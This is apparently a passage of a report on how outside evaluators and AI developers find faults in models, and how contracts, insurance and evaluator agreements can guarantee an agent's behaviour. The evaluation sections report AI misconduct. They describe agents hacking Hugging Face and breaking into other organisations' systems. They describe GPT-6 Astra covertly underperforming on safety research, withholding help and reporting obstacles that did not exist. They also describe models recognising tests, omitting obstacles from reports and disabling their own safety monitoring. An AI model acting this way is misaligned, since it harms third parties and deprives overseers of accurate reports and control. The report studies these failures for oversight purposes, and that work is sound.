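It is hard to separate what the investigators discovered from what OpenAI would have found alone, because OpenAI was running its own investigation at the same time and its account drew partly on their work. OpenAI's 37-page account and the investigators' 91-page one came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

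### Second tests of the same models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Anthropic examined OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), support for harmful actions, self-preservation and attempts to get round safety checks. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns. Most of the models showed some sycophancy, but o3 did not. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at deciding which instructions took priority and often declined to answer when they might be wrong.

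The exchange had no clear effect on either company's models. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in the meantime, was substantially better on sycophancy, invented facts and resistance to misuse, but Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, so the exchange couldn't confirm this. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the month the results came out, over a possible breach of its terms of use. A developer can't rely on rivals for monthly testing, even though they may be skilled testers.

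A second test can also contradict the first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an in-house test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

UK AISI found the opposite. It ran simulated hacking exercises to see whether the models would attack targets outside the scope of their task, for example by planting malicious code in software that others use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

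Both results may be accurate. Astra's rate in UK AISI's test fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope, so wording may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had also designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can improve on a known failure without improving on similar ones. Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but less safe in UK AISI's, which is a good reason to have a second test from people who didn't design the first.

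An outside evaluator's independence doesn't help when the model recognises both the evaluator's tests and the developer's. Transformer reported that Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that the model's frequent awareness of being evaluated made the results much less informative.

### What OpenAI's staff found first

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI discovered that Astra was doing strangely poor work on safety research. Staff complained that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

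OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on pairs of coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. The tasks in each pair used the same underlying code and differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored essentially the same on both.

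OpenAI then removed different kinds of runs to see what might explain the gap of 6 percentage points:

| Runs that OpenAI excluded | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs where Astra wrote that it would secretly withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs where Astra expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious, since some safety research involves tasks like training a model to evade monitors. The company found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. The table doesn't prove that ethical doubt caused the poor work, because some feature of the tasks could have caused both.

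An outside evaluator could have run the paired tasks through an API but would have been less likely to think of them, because the clue came from staff who used Astra for safety research and could compare it with other models. OpenAI could also test versions saved during training, and found that the gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the automated graders used in that training favoured quietly withholding help over refusing openly or doing the work. OpenAI doesn't know whether this grader caused the problem. It is developing new tests and monitors for covert underperformance and plans to adjust how it trains later models.

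OpenAI also searched records of its employees' ordinary work. In 0.25% of safety requests (2.5 per 1,000), Astra had written in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures leave out any cases where Astra didn't write its decision down. Although withholding help differs from falsely reporting that a task is finished, a customer with a limit of 1 such false report in 1,000 tasks would probably want to know about both.

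At least one outsider noticed something similar. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes keltan, a user who makes videos about AI risk for the research organisation MIRI. In September, keltan had reported that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into that work but not into videos for a youth arts charity. This was suggestive at best, because the two jobs differed in many ways and keltan already disliked OpenAI. OpenAI could rule out most such differences with the paired tasks.

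In-house testing also reportedly led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the tests had shown more deception than in earlier models. OpenAI did release the later GPT-6.2 models, although it had found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, as Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes. Of all the findings here, this is the closest to the coding agent's problem, and OpenAI disclosed it itself.

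### Tests that cause harm

Outsourcing can introduce risks that in-house testing doesn't have. Anthropic reported that the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026 involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of its outside evaluation partners. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the models online, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted by Willison (2026). In six runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither the organisations nor Anthropic noticed at the time.

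Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed included an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 independent runs would have a 12% chance of including one. A developer could therefore use a faulty environment for a long time without seeing any harm.

When one organisation writes the instructions and another builds the environment, each may assume that the other has disabled internet access. They could easily check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run.

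In-house testing isn't safe either, since the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. The risk remains even when a test is configured correctly. UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic engaged METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks after finding a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic said METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR and Redwood Research had a narrower scope at OpenAI, where the investigation covered a fixed set of dates.

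### Comparing the two kinds of work

It would be a mistake to count these findings and conclude that outsiders or staff are better at finding problems. The cases differ in time, access and subject all at once:

| Work | Evaluators and time | Main access | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, 2025 | METR, about ten weeks | Full report, internal critique, answers from staff | Corrected its account of training |
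| Opus 4.6 reviews, March and May 2026 | METR | Unpublished material behind each report | Prepared revised reports |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, one month | Internal models and private data from four companies | The summary names no specific change |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers | Supplied more data and used the findings in its own report |
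| Cross-company tests, 2025 | Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, one summer | Released models | No change clearly due to the tests |
| Astra's underperformance | OpenAI staff, August to November 2026 | Daily use, internal logs, versions saved during training | Began developing new tests and monitors |

Developers also chose the evaluators and decided what they could see. In the Frontier Risk Report, companies could withdraw without METR disclosing it. Suppose ten companies join a study like this, five have serious problems, and three of those five withdraw. The published results will show serious problems at two of seven companies, or 29%, when the true share is 50%.

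Published findings also depend on what developers are willing to disclose. OpenAI reported Astra's underperformance 76 days after discovering it, and could have kept it private. A company that publishes its most embarrassing discoveries will make its in-house team look effective and its models look bad. A company that publishes nothing may have a better or worse team.

None of the cases has a control, so nobody knows what would have happened without the outside evaluators. Anthropic might have noticed its mistake about training pressure a month later or not at all.

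A developer could learn more by comparing lists of problems that staff and outsiders had found separately. Suppose staff find 20 faults, outsiders find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the faults that staff knew about. If they also found a quarter of all faults, the total is

total faults ≈ (20 × 10) / 5 = 40

The two teams have found 25 different faults between them, so an estimated 15 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious faults, and embedded evaluators will get hints from staff. Both effects increase the overlap, so more than 15 faults probably remain undiscovered.

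A controlled experiment would be better still. Researchers could train models with hidden faults, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their saboteurs, and give them to an in-house team and an outside team with the same time and budget. Giving some outsiders the same access as staff would show whether the other outsiders missed faults for lack of skill or lack of information. The experiment would have to be large. If one team caught 80% of the faulty models and the other 60%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 80 faulty models per team, according to the formula for comparing two versions of an agent.

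## How can a contract give a buyer rights over a model's measured behaviour?

Even after a good evaluation, the customer bears the loss if the agent misbehaves. A contract can shift some of that loss to the developer. For example, the developer might promise that its agent makes false reports in fewer than 1 task in 1,000, and agree to pay if a test shows otherwise. The value of this promise depends on whether the customer can detect and prove a breach.

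### Legal rights and economic rights

What people are legally entitled to can differ from what they can expect to get. Barzel defines an economic right in terms of people's expected ability to benefit from an asset, whatever the law entitles them to (quoted in Foss, 2007, *Barzel on Property Rights*). Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, treat the strength of such a right as a probability. For example, people have a legal right to walk through Central Park at 11 at night, but a robber may stop them from enjoying that right. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones because the police and courts back them.

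Suppose a contract entitles a bank to $1 million if the agent exceeds its limit. The bank has a 60% chance of noticing a breach. If it notices, it spends $100,000 on arbitration and has a 50% chance of winning. On average it recovers $300,000 and spends $60,000 per breach, so its right is worth $240,000 when a breach occurs. Better logs that raised the chance of winning to 90% would double that to $480,000, although the bank's legal right would be the same.

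Barzel describes unmeasured value as lying in the "public domain", where either the buyer or the seller can capture it. In *The Role of Contract in Quality Assurance*, Barzel (2000) says that sellers will supply low levels of any desirable quality that a contract leaves out, unless something else protects it. For example, a developer that guarantees only honest reports could switch to a cheaper model that fails more often but reports its failures. A customer can also capture value, for example by saving its hardest jobs for an agent priced at a flat rate per task.

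### Guarantees, long relationships and in-house work

Barzel (2005), in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, compared several ways to trade goods whose quality is hard to measure:

| Arrangement | When the buyer measures | Measurement needed | What restrains the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer beware | Before buying | Whatever satisfies the buyer | Little, once the sale is complete |
| Guarantee | During use | Objective and verifiable | The courts |
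| Long relationship | During use | Can be subjective | The loss of future business |
| One firm does both steps | As the work requires | Less in total | Employees gain little by manipulating quality |

Measuring a product during use is often cheap. Barzel's 1982 article uses the example of new cars, whose owners discover defects by driving them. Without a guarantee, buyers would inspect several cars before choosing one. A seller that offers a guarantee can therefore raise the price to cover the expected cost of repairs and add a premium for sparing buyers those inspections. Used cars rarely come with guarantees because the seller can't cheaply check whether a buyer's complaint is justified.

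The developer of the coding agent could make a similar offer. If each customer would otherwise spend $12,500 on its own test, a guarantee that replaced the test would be worth the payments the customer expects to receive plus up to $12,500. But the developer would need logs to determine whether a false report came from its agent or from a customer's faulty test server.

In a long relationship, the buyer can respond to a drop in quality without having to prove it. A bank's programmers may sense that the agent's reports have become less reliable and start giving the agent less work. The developer then loses business, even though no court would accept the programmers' impression as evidence of a breach. Barzel (2005) notes that most agreements use a guarantee for what the parties can verify and rely on the relationship for the rest.

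Reputation works less well through a chain of suppliers, because it can fail at every link. If a bank's software supplier uses the agent, the bank has no direct relationship with the developer, but a written guarantee could pass along the chain with the product. Barzel also predicted in 2000 that people would use contracts more once a standard for measuring a quality emerged, so an agreed definition of a false report would probably lead to more guarantees.

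In-house production avoids some measurement. Williamson argued that firms produce in-house because a supplier who invests in serving one buyer becomes dependent on that buyer. Barzel considered this dependence a special case of the difficulty of measuring what each side contributes and receives.

### Building a guarantee clause

A guarantee of the agent's behaviour needs at least six parts:

| Part | Example for the coding agent | Problem it addresses |
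|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model, tools, instructions and monitor in use on 1 March | The developer tests one system and supplies another |
| Test | 19,400 tasks drawn at random from the customer's work, with a written definition of a false report | Either side picks tasks that suit it |
| Threshold | No more than 12 false reports | The parties disagree about what a sample proves |
| Tester | A named evaluator that neither side can replace alone | One side grades its own claim |
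| Retest trigger | Any change to the system, plus quarters chosen at random | An update makes the old result obsolete |
| Remedy | A payment of $1 million and a return to the previous version | The customer proves a breach but gets nothing for it |

The threshold is a count because no sample can show for certain whether the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. As calculated earlier, an agent at the limit would fail this test 95% of the time, and an agent at half the limit would pass it 80% of the time.

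Honest parties can still disagree about individual reports. Palfrey and Romer, in *Warranties, performance, and the resolution of buyer-seller disputes*, model a market where neither the buyer nor the seller can judge quality perfectly. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, and the buyer complains whenever a product seems bad. Buyers then complain about 90% of bad products, and sellers wrongly reject 10% of those complaints. Buyers also complain wrongly about 10% of good products, and sellers reject 90% of those complaints. In both cases, 9% of sales end in a dispute even though both parties are honest.

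A named tester can settle these disputes, but Palfrey and Romer found that even a free, unbiased and perfectly accurate way of resolving disputes can make a market less efficient. It changes which claims buyers find worth making, and each claim takes time and money from both sides. Testing a large random sample once would avoid many separate arguments over single reports.

### Clauses in use

On 28 September 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, issued a clause for contracts involving large language models. It took effect on 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

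The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, using benchmarks it didn't have to show the contractor. Secret benchmarks are harder to train for, but they make it hard for a contractor to challenge a bad result. The draft also included triggers for retesting. Contractors had to make reasonable efforts to offer a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days, and to report changes that weakened safeguards within seven days of identifying them.

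The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated tests and lets it suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor's main duty is to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. A court could examine those efforts, but the duty doesn't require the model to achieve any measured result.

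Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA dropped most of this language, which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called "unworkable" both technically and contractually in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Barzel's theory predicts such an omission when the parties can't verify a quality. The clause still allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found the meaning of that phrase unclear.

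The clause may be more useful for proving what an agent did. Systems that work in several steps must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps they record, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. These could show whether a coding agent ran its tests, provided the agent hasn't falsified the record. Contractors must also report a material violation within 72 hours, but only once they actually know about it, so they have little reason to look for violations. A contractor also might not control the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors that build on another company's model to get matching promises from that company.

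Some service agreements take away the buyer's right to test the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up's licence that would have barred a leading law school from any "test or review" of its product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Under the original terms, it would have struggled to enforce even a generous guarantee, because it couldn't have gathered the evidence for a claim.

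Insurance policies contain the clearest numerical thresholds. In early 2026, the insurer Mosaic and the reinsurer Munich Re offered up to €15 million of cover against AI systems missing an agreed accuracy target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* mentions possible targets such as valuing a property within 10% of its sale price, detecting 95% of defects or identifying 98% of fraudulent transactions. In each case, it eventually becomes clear whether the system was right. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company studies how a model was built and uses its past performance to estimate how likely it is to miss the target.

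An insurer would need similar data on the coding agent. Suppose a policy pays $500 for each false report, and the agent does 100,000 tasks a year. After 3,000 clean runs, the insurer can be confident only that the rate of false reports is below 1 in 1,000, so it must allow for up to 100 of them a year, or $50,000. After 150,000 clean runs, it would have to allow for only about two, or $1,000.

The start-up AIUC combines insurance with an audit. Fortune (2025) reports that its auditors try to make agents leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and that safer systems could get better terms. An insurer that pays for failures has its own reason to want an accurate audit.

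### When does a penalty deter cheating?

Suppose the developer can gain an amount *g* by cheating, for example by supplying a cheaper model that makes more false reports. The customer inspects the agent in a share *q* of contract periods. An inspection flags a cheating developer with probability *d*, the detection rate, and an honest one with probability *f*, the false-alarm rate. A flagged developer pays a penalty *P*.

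An honest seller can expect to pay *qfP* per period, and a cheating one *qdP*. Cheating doesn't pay if the difference is at least as large as the gain:

*q*(*d* − *f*)*P* ≥ *g*

Take a gain of $100,000, a penalty of $1 million and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The customer then has to inspect this often:

| Detection rate | Share of periods to inspect | Honest seller's expected penalties per period |
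|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | $5,900 |
| 30% | 40% | $20,000 |
| 10% | Inspecting every period isn't enough | $50,000 if inspected every period |

With a 10% detection rate, cheating adds only $50,000 to the seller's expected penalties, half of what the seller gains by cheating. To offset that gain, the penalty would have to be $2 million, with an inspection every period. An honest seller would then expect to pay $100,000 in penalties per period.

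When the customer inspects just often enough, an honest seller's expected penalties are *gf*/(*d* − *f*). A larger penalty doesn't change this figure, but it makes the seller's losses larger and less frequent. With a 90% detection rate and a penalty of $10 million, the customer could inspect only 1.2% of the time, and an honest seller would still pay $5,900 on average. Sellers will try to raise their prices to cover these costs, and a small developer might refuse a contract that could bankrupt it.

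More accurate tests help both sides. An agent at the limit fails the 3,000-run test, which allows no false reports, 95% of the time, but an agent at half the limit also fails it 78% of the time. The customer would have to run this test in nearly 60% of periods, and an honest seller with the better agent would expect to pay about $450,000 per period. With the 19,400-run test, the customer could inspect in 13% of periods, and the honest seller would expect to pay about $27,000 per period. At $2 a run, the larger test costs only $32,800 more in computing.

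Contracts often limit the penalty. GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so on a $400,000 order the contractor would pay at most $100,000. That alone couldn't deter a seller who would gain $100,000 by cheating, unless the government inspected every time with a perfect test. Losing the rest of the order, and later ones, would add to the penalty. US courts also generally refuse to enforce agreed damages that are unreasonably large compared with the harm.

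Giving contractors a right to fix violations can weaken deterrence further. GSA's June draft made contractors liable for these costs only if they failed to correct a violation after written notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This protects honest contractors from false alarms, but a dishonest one could cheat until it received a notice and then comply. A contract could avoid this by making the contractor repay what it gained from the violation before the notice.

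The calculation also assumes that the seller can't tell which periods the customer will inspect. If the agent recognises inspections and behaves better during them, the detection rate falls.

### Contracts that adapt to results

Ordinary prices do little to reward quality. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen write in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) that charging by the amount of text a model processes can encourage long answers, while a flat subscription can encourage providers to use a weaker model to save money. Two papers from 2026 study payments based on measured results.

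Saig and colleagues consider a customer who can't see which model a provider has used. Their contracts combine a free, rough signal of quality with an optional paid check. Each contract fixes in advance which signals lead to a check and what the provider earns after each result. The aim is to make it worthwhile for the provider to use the better model, at the lowest total cost to the customer.

The researchers tried this with three older OpenAI models and a set of 805 prompts. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly check compared the answer with one from a reference model. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without checking it, and checked every short answer, paying $0.47 if it was good. Assuming a good answer was worth $2, the customer gained $1.00 per prompt on average, 14% more than under the best contract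 that didn't adapt.

In a second experiment, the customer ran a few tests on a model's software fixes and could then pay for more. When further tests were cheap, it was best to run them on models that had passed all the first tests. As the price rose, it became better to run them only on models that had failed all the first tests, and eventually to buy no further tests.

Checking can also use up the whole benefit of a better model. In one of the paper's examples, the better model is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, and a check costs another 1. If the free signal is uninformative, the customer has to pay for both the model and the check, which together cost 2, and so gains nothing.

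Saig and colleagues also found that when checks are random, the customer can always save money by checking less often and paying more after a good result, so no contract is the cheapest. This resembles raising the penalty and inspecting less in the deterrence calculation. A cheapest contract does exist if a check can only reduce the payment, or if the customer can't commit in advance to how often it will check.

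Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study customers who can leave at any time. Contracts that would work for a fixed period can fail with such customers. Suppose a customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that reaches a success more cheaply. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of coding tasks at $27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. The expected cost of a first success is therefore about $44 with Opus ($27.03/0.61) and about $16 with Sonnet ($8.05/0.50). Paying more per success wouldn't help, because the payment is the same for both models. A contract that pays only if every task succeeds also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider never gets paid.

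The solution is for the customer to pay a fixed sum at the end if the record looks at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. The customer keeps a running ratio, *M*, which starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The provider gets paid if *M* ends at 1 or below, as it does after three successes and two failures (about 0.91) but not after one of each (about 1.05).

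The smallest sum that deters cheating is the provider's saving from cheating divided by the largest difference between detection rate and false-alarm rate that any test of the record could achieve. This is the deterrence condition with an inspection every time, calculated for the exit rule that requires the largest sum.

Honest providers can go unpaid under this contract. If the customer leaves after a single attempt, a provider using Opus goes unpaid 39% of the time. The customer can limit an honest provider's risk to at most 5%, no matter when the customer leaves, by withholding payment only when *M* exceeds 20. The fixed sum then has to be larger, because a cheating provider will also get paid more often.

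To use this ratio, the customer must know both models' success rates. Velasevic and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only the promised rate. For the coding agent, the customer could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99 after each honest report and by 10.99 after each false one, and withhold payment if the final score exceeds 20. Over 100 tasks, one false report gives a score of about 4, so the developer gets paid, while two give a score of about 45, so the customer withholds payment. A developer that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, even if the customer checks the score after every task and chooses when to leave. But this holds only if the risk of a false report on each task stays at or below 1 in 1,000 whatever happened on earlier tasks. A run of tasks from one faulty software project could break that condition.

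Velasevic and colleagues assume the customer has enough bargaining power to set these terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that if a few providers dominate the market, only large buyers may be able to negotiate payment by results.

### Effort moves to what the contract measures

Rewarding one quality can make others worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks. In a simple version of the model, a worker chooses efforts *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

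*β*₁*t*₁ + *β*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort, and *C* is the cost to the worker of the total effort. The worker will do both tasks only if the rewards are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, *β*₂ is zero, and any reward for the first draws all the effort away from the second. If the worker would do some of both tasks for a fixed wage, the employer may do better to offer no bonus. For example, paying teachers based on test scores can lead them to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

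A strong penalty for false reports could lead the developer to neglect other errors. Suppose the agent makes 2 false reports and 20 hidden coding errors per 1,000 tasks. Each false report costs the customer $10,000 and each coding error $1,000, so the total loss is $40,000. The developer then moves engineers from coding errors to false reports, and the agent now makes 0.5 false reports and 40 coding errors per 1,000 tasks. False reports have fallen by three quarters, but the customer's total loss has risen to $45,000.

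The developer could also meet the limit by training the agent to say after every task that it couldn't confirm the result. The customer can prevent this by requiring the agent to complete, and correctly report as complete, a minimum share of tasks. Coding errors that surface months later are harder to include, which is a reason to keep the penalty for false reports moderate.

Public agencies have the same problem. Ho and colleagues examined a US Social Security Administration performance plan that set a target of processing initial disability claims in 215 days. The agency relied on automation to meet that target, but the plan included almost nothing about how it would measure the accuracy of the automated steps. Ho and colleagues also cite research on agencies that, once their budgets depended on results, set themselves targets they knew they could meet. A developer that has already tested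 its agent privately could propose an easy threshold for the same reason.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open?

No contract can anticipate everything an AI agent might do. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that ownership matters because it carries *residual control rights*, the rights to decide how an asset is used in every situation the contract doesn't cover. The developer owns the model, so unless the contract provides otherwise, it decides when to retrain the agent, withdraw an old version or change the monitor.

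Control affects how much each side will invest. Suppose a bank could spend $300,000 adapting its systems to one version of the agent and save $500,000. Once the bank has spent the money, the developer could threaten to withdraw that version unless it gets half of the savings. The bank would then get only $250,000 back on the $300,000 it spent. If it expects this, it won't invest, and the two sides lose a joint gain of $200,000. A right to keep the version at a fixed price would protect the bank, but the developer might then spend less on improvements, because the bank could refuse to pay more for them. Grossman and Hart concluded that control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

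Control rights are also useful for safety because the holder can use them without proving a breach. GSA's June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had "satisfactorily addressed" performance problems, a phrase the parties could dispute. The final clause lets the government suspend the model at any time. A bank could similarly keep the right to return to the previous version of the coding agent, or to require a person's approval before the agent changes a payment system.

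Giving the buyer more control doesn't always make a model safer for others. GSA's March draft would have barred models from refusing government requests based on the contractor's own policies. Such a rule could stop a contractor from refusing legitimate work, but it could also remove safeguards that protect third parties.

### Which properties can a developer guarantee?

A guarantee works best when a tester can count failures in an agreed sample and neither side can easily manipulate the result. The ratings below are a judgement based on how well current tests perform:

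| Property | Can a developer guarantee it? | Useful protection for what remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely claims to have run tests that it didn't run | Yes, as a count in a random sample with reliable logs | The right to return to an earlier version |
| A monitor catches known failures | Yes, on a fixed set of recorded cases | Retests after updates |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Partly, for listed types of request and attack | Suspension when someone finds a new attack |
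| The agent's code stays reliable for months | Partly, through a warranty on later defects | A long relationship |
| The agent respects its limits on jobs lasting days | Only weakly, because tests are costly and incomplete | Human approval and the right to stop the job |
| The agent never hides its aims or underperforms on purpose | No | Restricted access, suspension and liability |

A developer could still promise to take specific steps related to the properties in the last two rows, such as running a named test, keeping complete logs or reporting incidents within three days. An arbitrator can verify those steps even if nobody can verify the agent's aims. But customers may mistake a promise about procedure for a promise about behaviour.

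Reputation can protect qualities that customers notice but can't prove. The deterrence condition still applies, with lost future profit in place of the penalty. Suppose a customer is worth $200,000 in future profit and has a 60% chance of leaving if the developer cheats and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Cheating would then cost the developer $110,000 in expected future profit, just enough to outweigh a gain of $100,000. Reputation does much less to prevent failures that customers never notice, or failures so profitable that the developer would accept losing the customers.

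*Liability*, a legal duty to pay for harm, can cover failures the parties never thought to test for. The injured party has to prove the harm and what caused it, but may not need to know how often the agent fails. Liability can also protect people outside the contract. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a guarantee between OpenAI and its customers would have given Hugging Face no claim.

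Munich Re notes that court decisions haven't clearly established who is liable when an AI product causes harm. Liability also deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If an agent could cause $500 million of harm and its developer has $50 million, the developer can lose only a tenth of that. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the damage, but the insurer would have to estimate how often the agent fails.

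## What terms govern an outside evaluator's access and right to publish?

A guarantee that relies on a named evaluator also depends on the contract between that evaluator and the developer. For the coding agent, this contract determines which version the evaluator sees, which engineers it can question and what it may tell customers. An evaluator could find false reports in 10 tasks per 1,000, ten times the limit, and have no right to publish the figure.

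### Scope and access

The *scope* is the set of claims, systems and dates that the evaluator may examine. A narrow scope keeps outsiders away from unrelated secrets and helps both sides plan their costs, but it also gives the developer a say in which questions the evaluator asks. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz quotes them, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to these claims and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo noticed some other model falsely reporting that it had finished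 its work, it would probably need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a wider study in October, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

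Poor access can weaken a finding even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's early evaluation of o3. METR warned that its set-up could not withstand sandbagging, and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Similarly, an evaluator of the coding agent could conclude little from 3,000 apparently honest final reports alone, but much more if it could compare each report with the agent's reasoning and a reliable log.

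Nobody can list in advance everything an evaluator will need, so the contract also has to specify what happens when the evaluator asks for more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant each request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to grant a request, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then know which conclusions to trust less, although the evidence will still be missing.

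A fixed end date for the visit makes costs predictable, but it can discourage evaluators from pursuing something they discover in the last week. If the developer schedules each review, it may pick times when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, as in American nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The main drawback, apart from cost, is that evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

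### Interviews, attestation and approval of staff

Employees often know things that no document records, such as which test everyone ignores. But developers have less control over what people say than over which files they share. OpenAI therefore selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story.

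Suppose 10 of a developer's 200 engineers know that the false-report test leaves out projects with slow test servers. An evaluator who interviews 20 engineers at random has a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If the developer chooses the 20, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the evaluator won't know what it is. The developer might lower the chance without meaning to, for example by choosing managers, who have never had to run the test.

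METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with employees. Employees may hold back or soften what they know if a manager is listening, and privacy doesn't help if they expect the company to find out afterwards what they said.

Apollo's contract also allows it to publish information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal confirmation. This prevents an engineer's mistaken or careless remark from appearing in a public report as fact. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test before a release. If the test logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. If no logs exist, OpenAI has to confirm its own failure. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still won't know whether the missing information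 was serious.

Developers also want to approve individual evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is not unusual for inspections of sensitive sites. Countries can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could reject the most capable critic and claim the reason was security. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring a written reason for each rejection and letting the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

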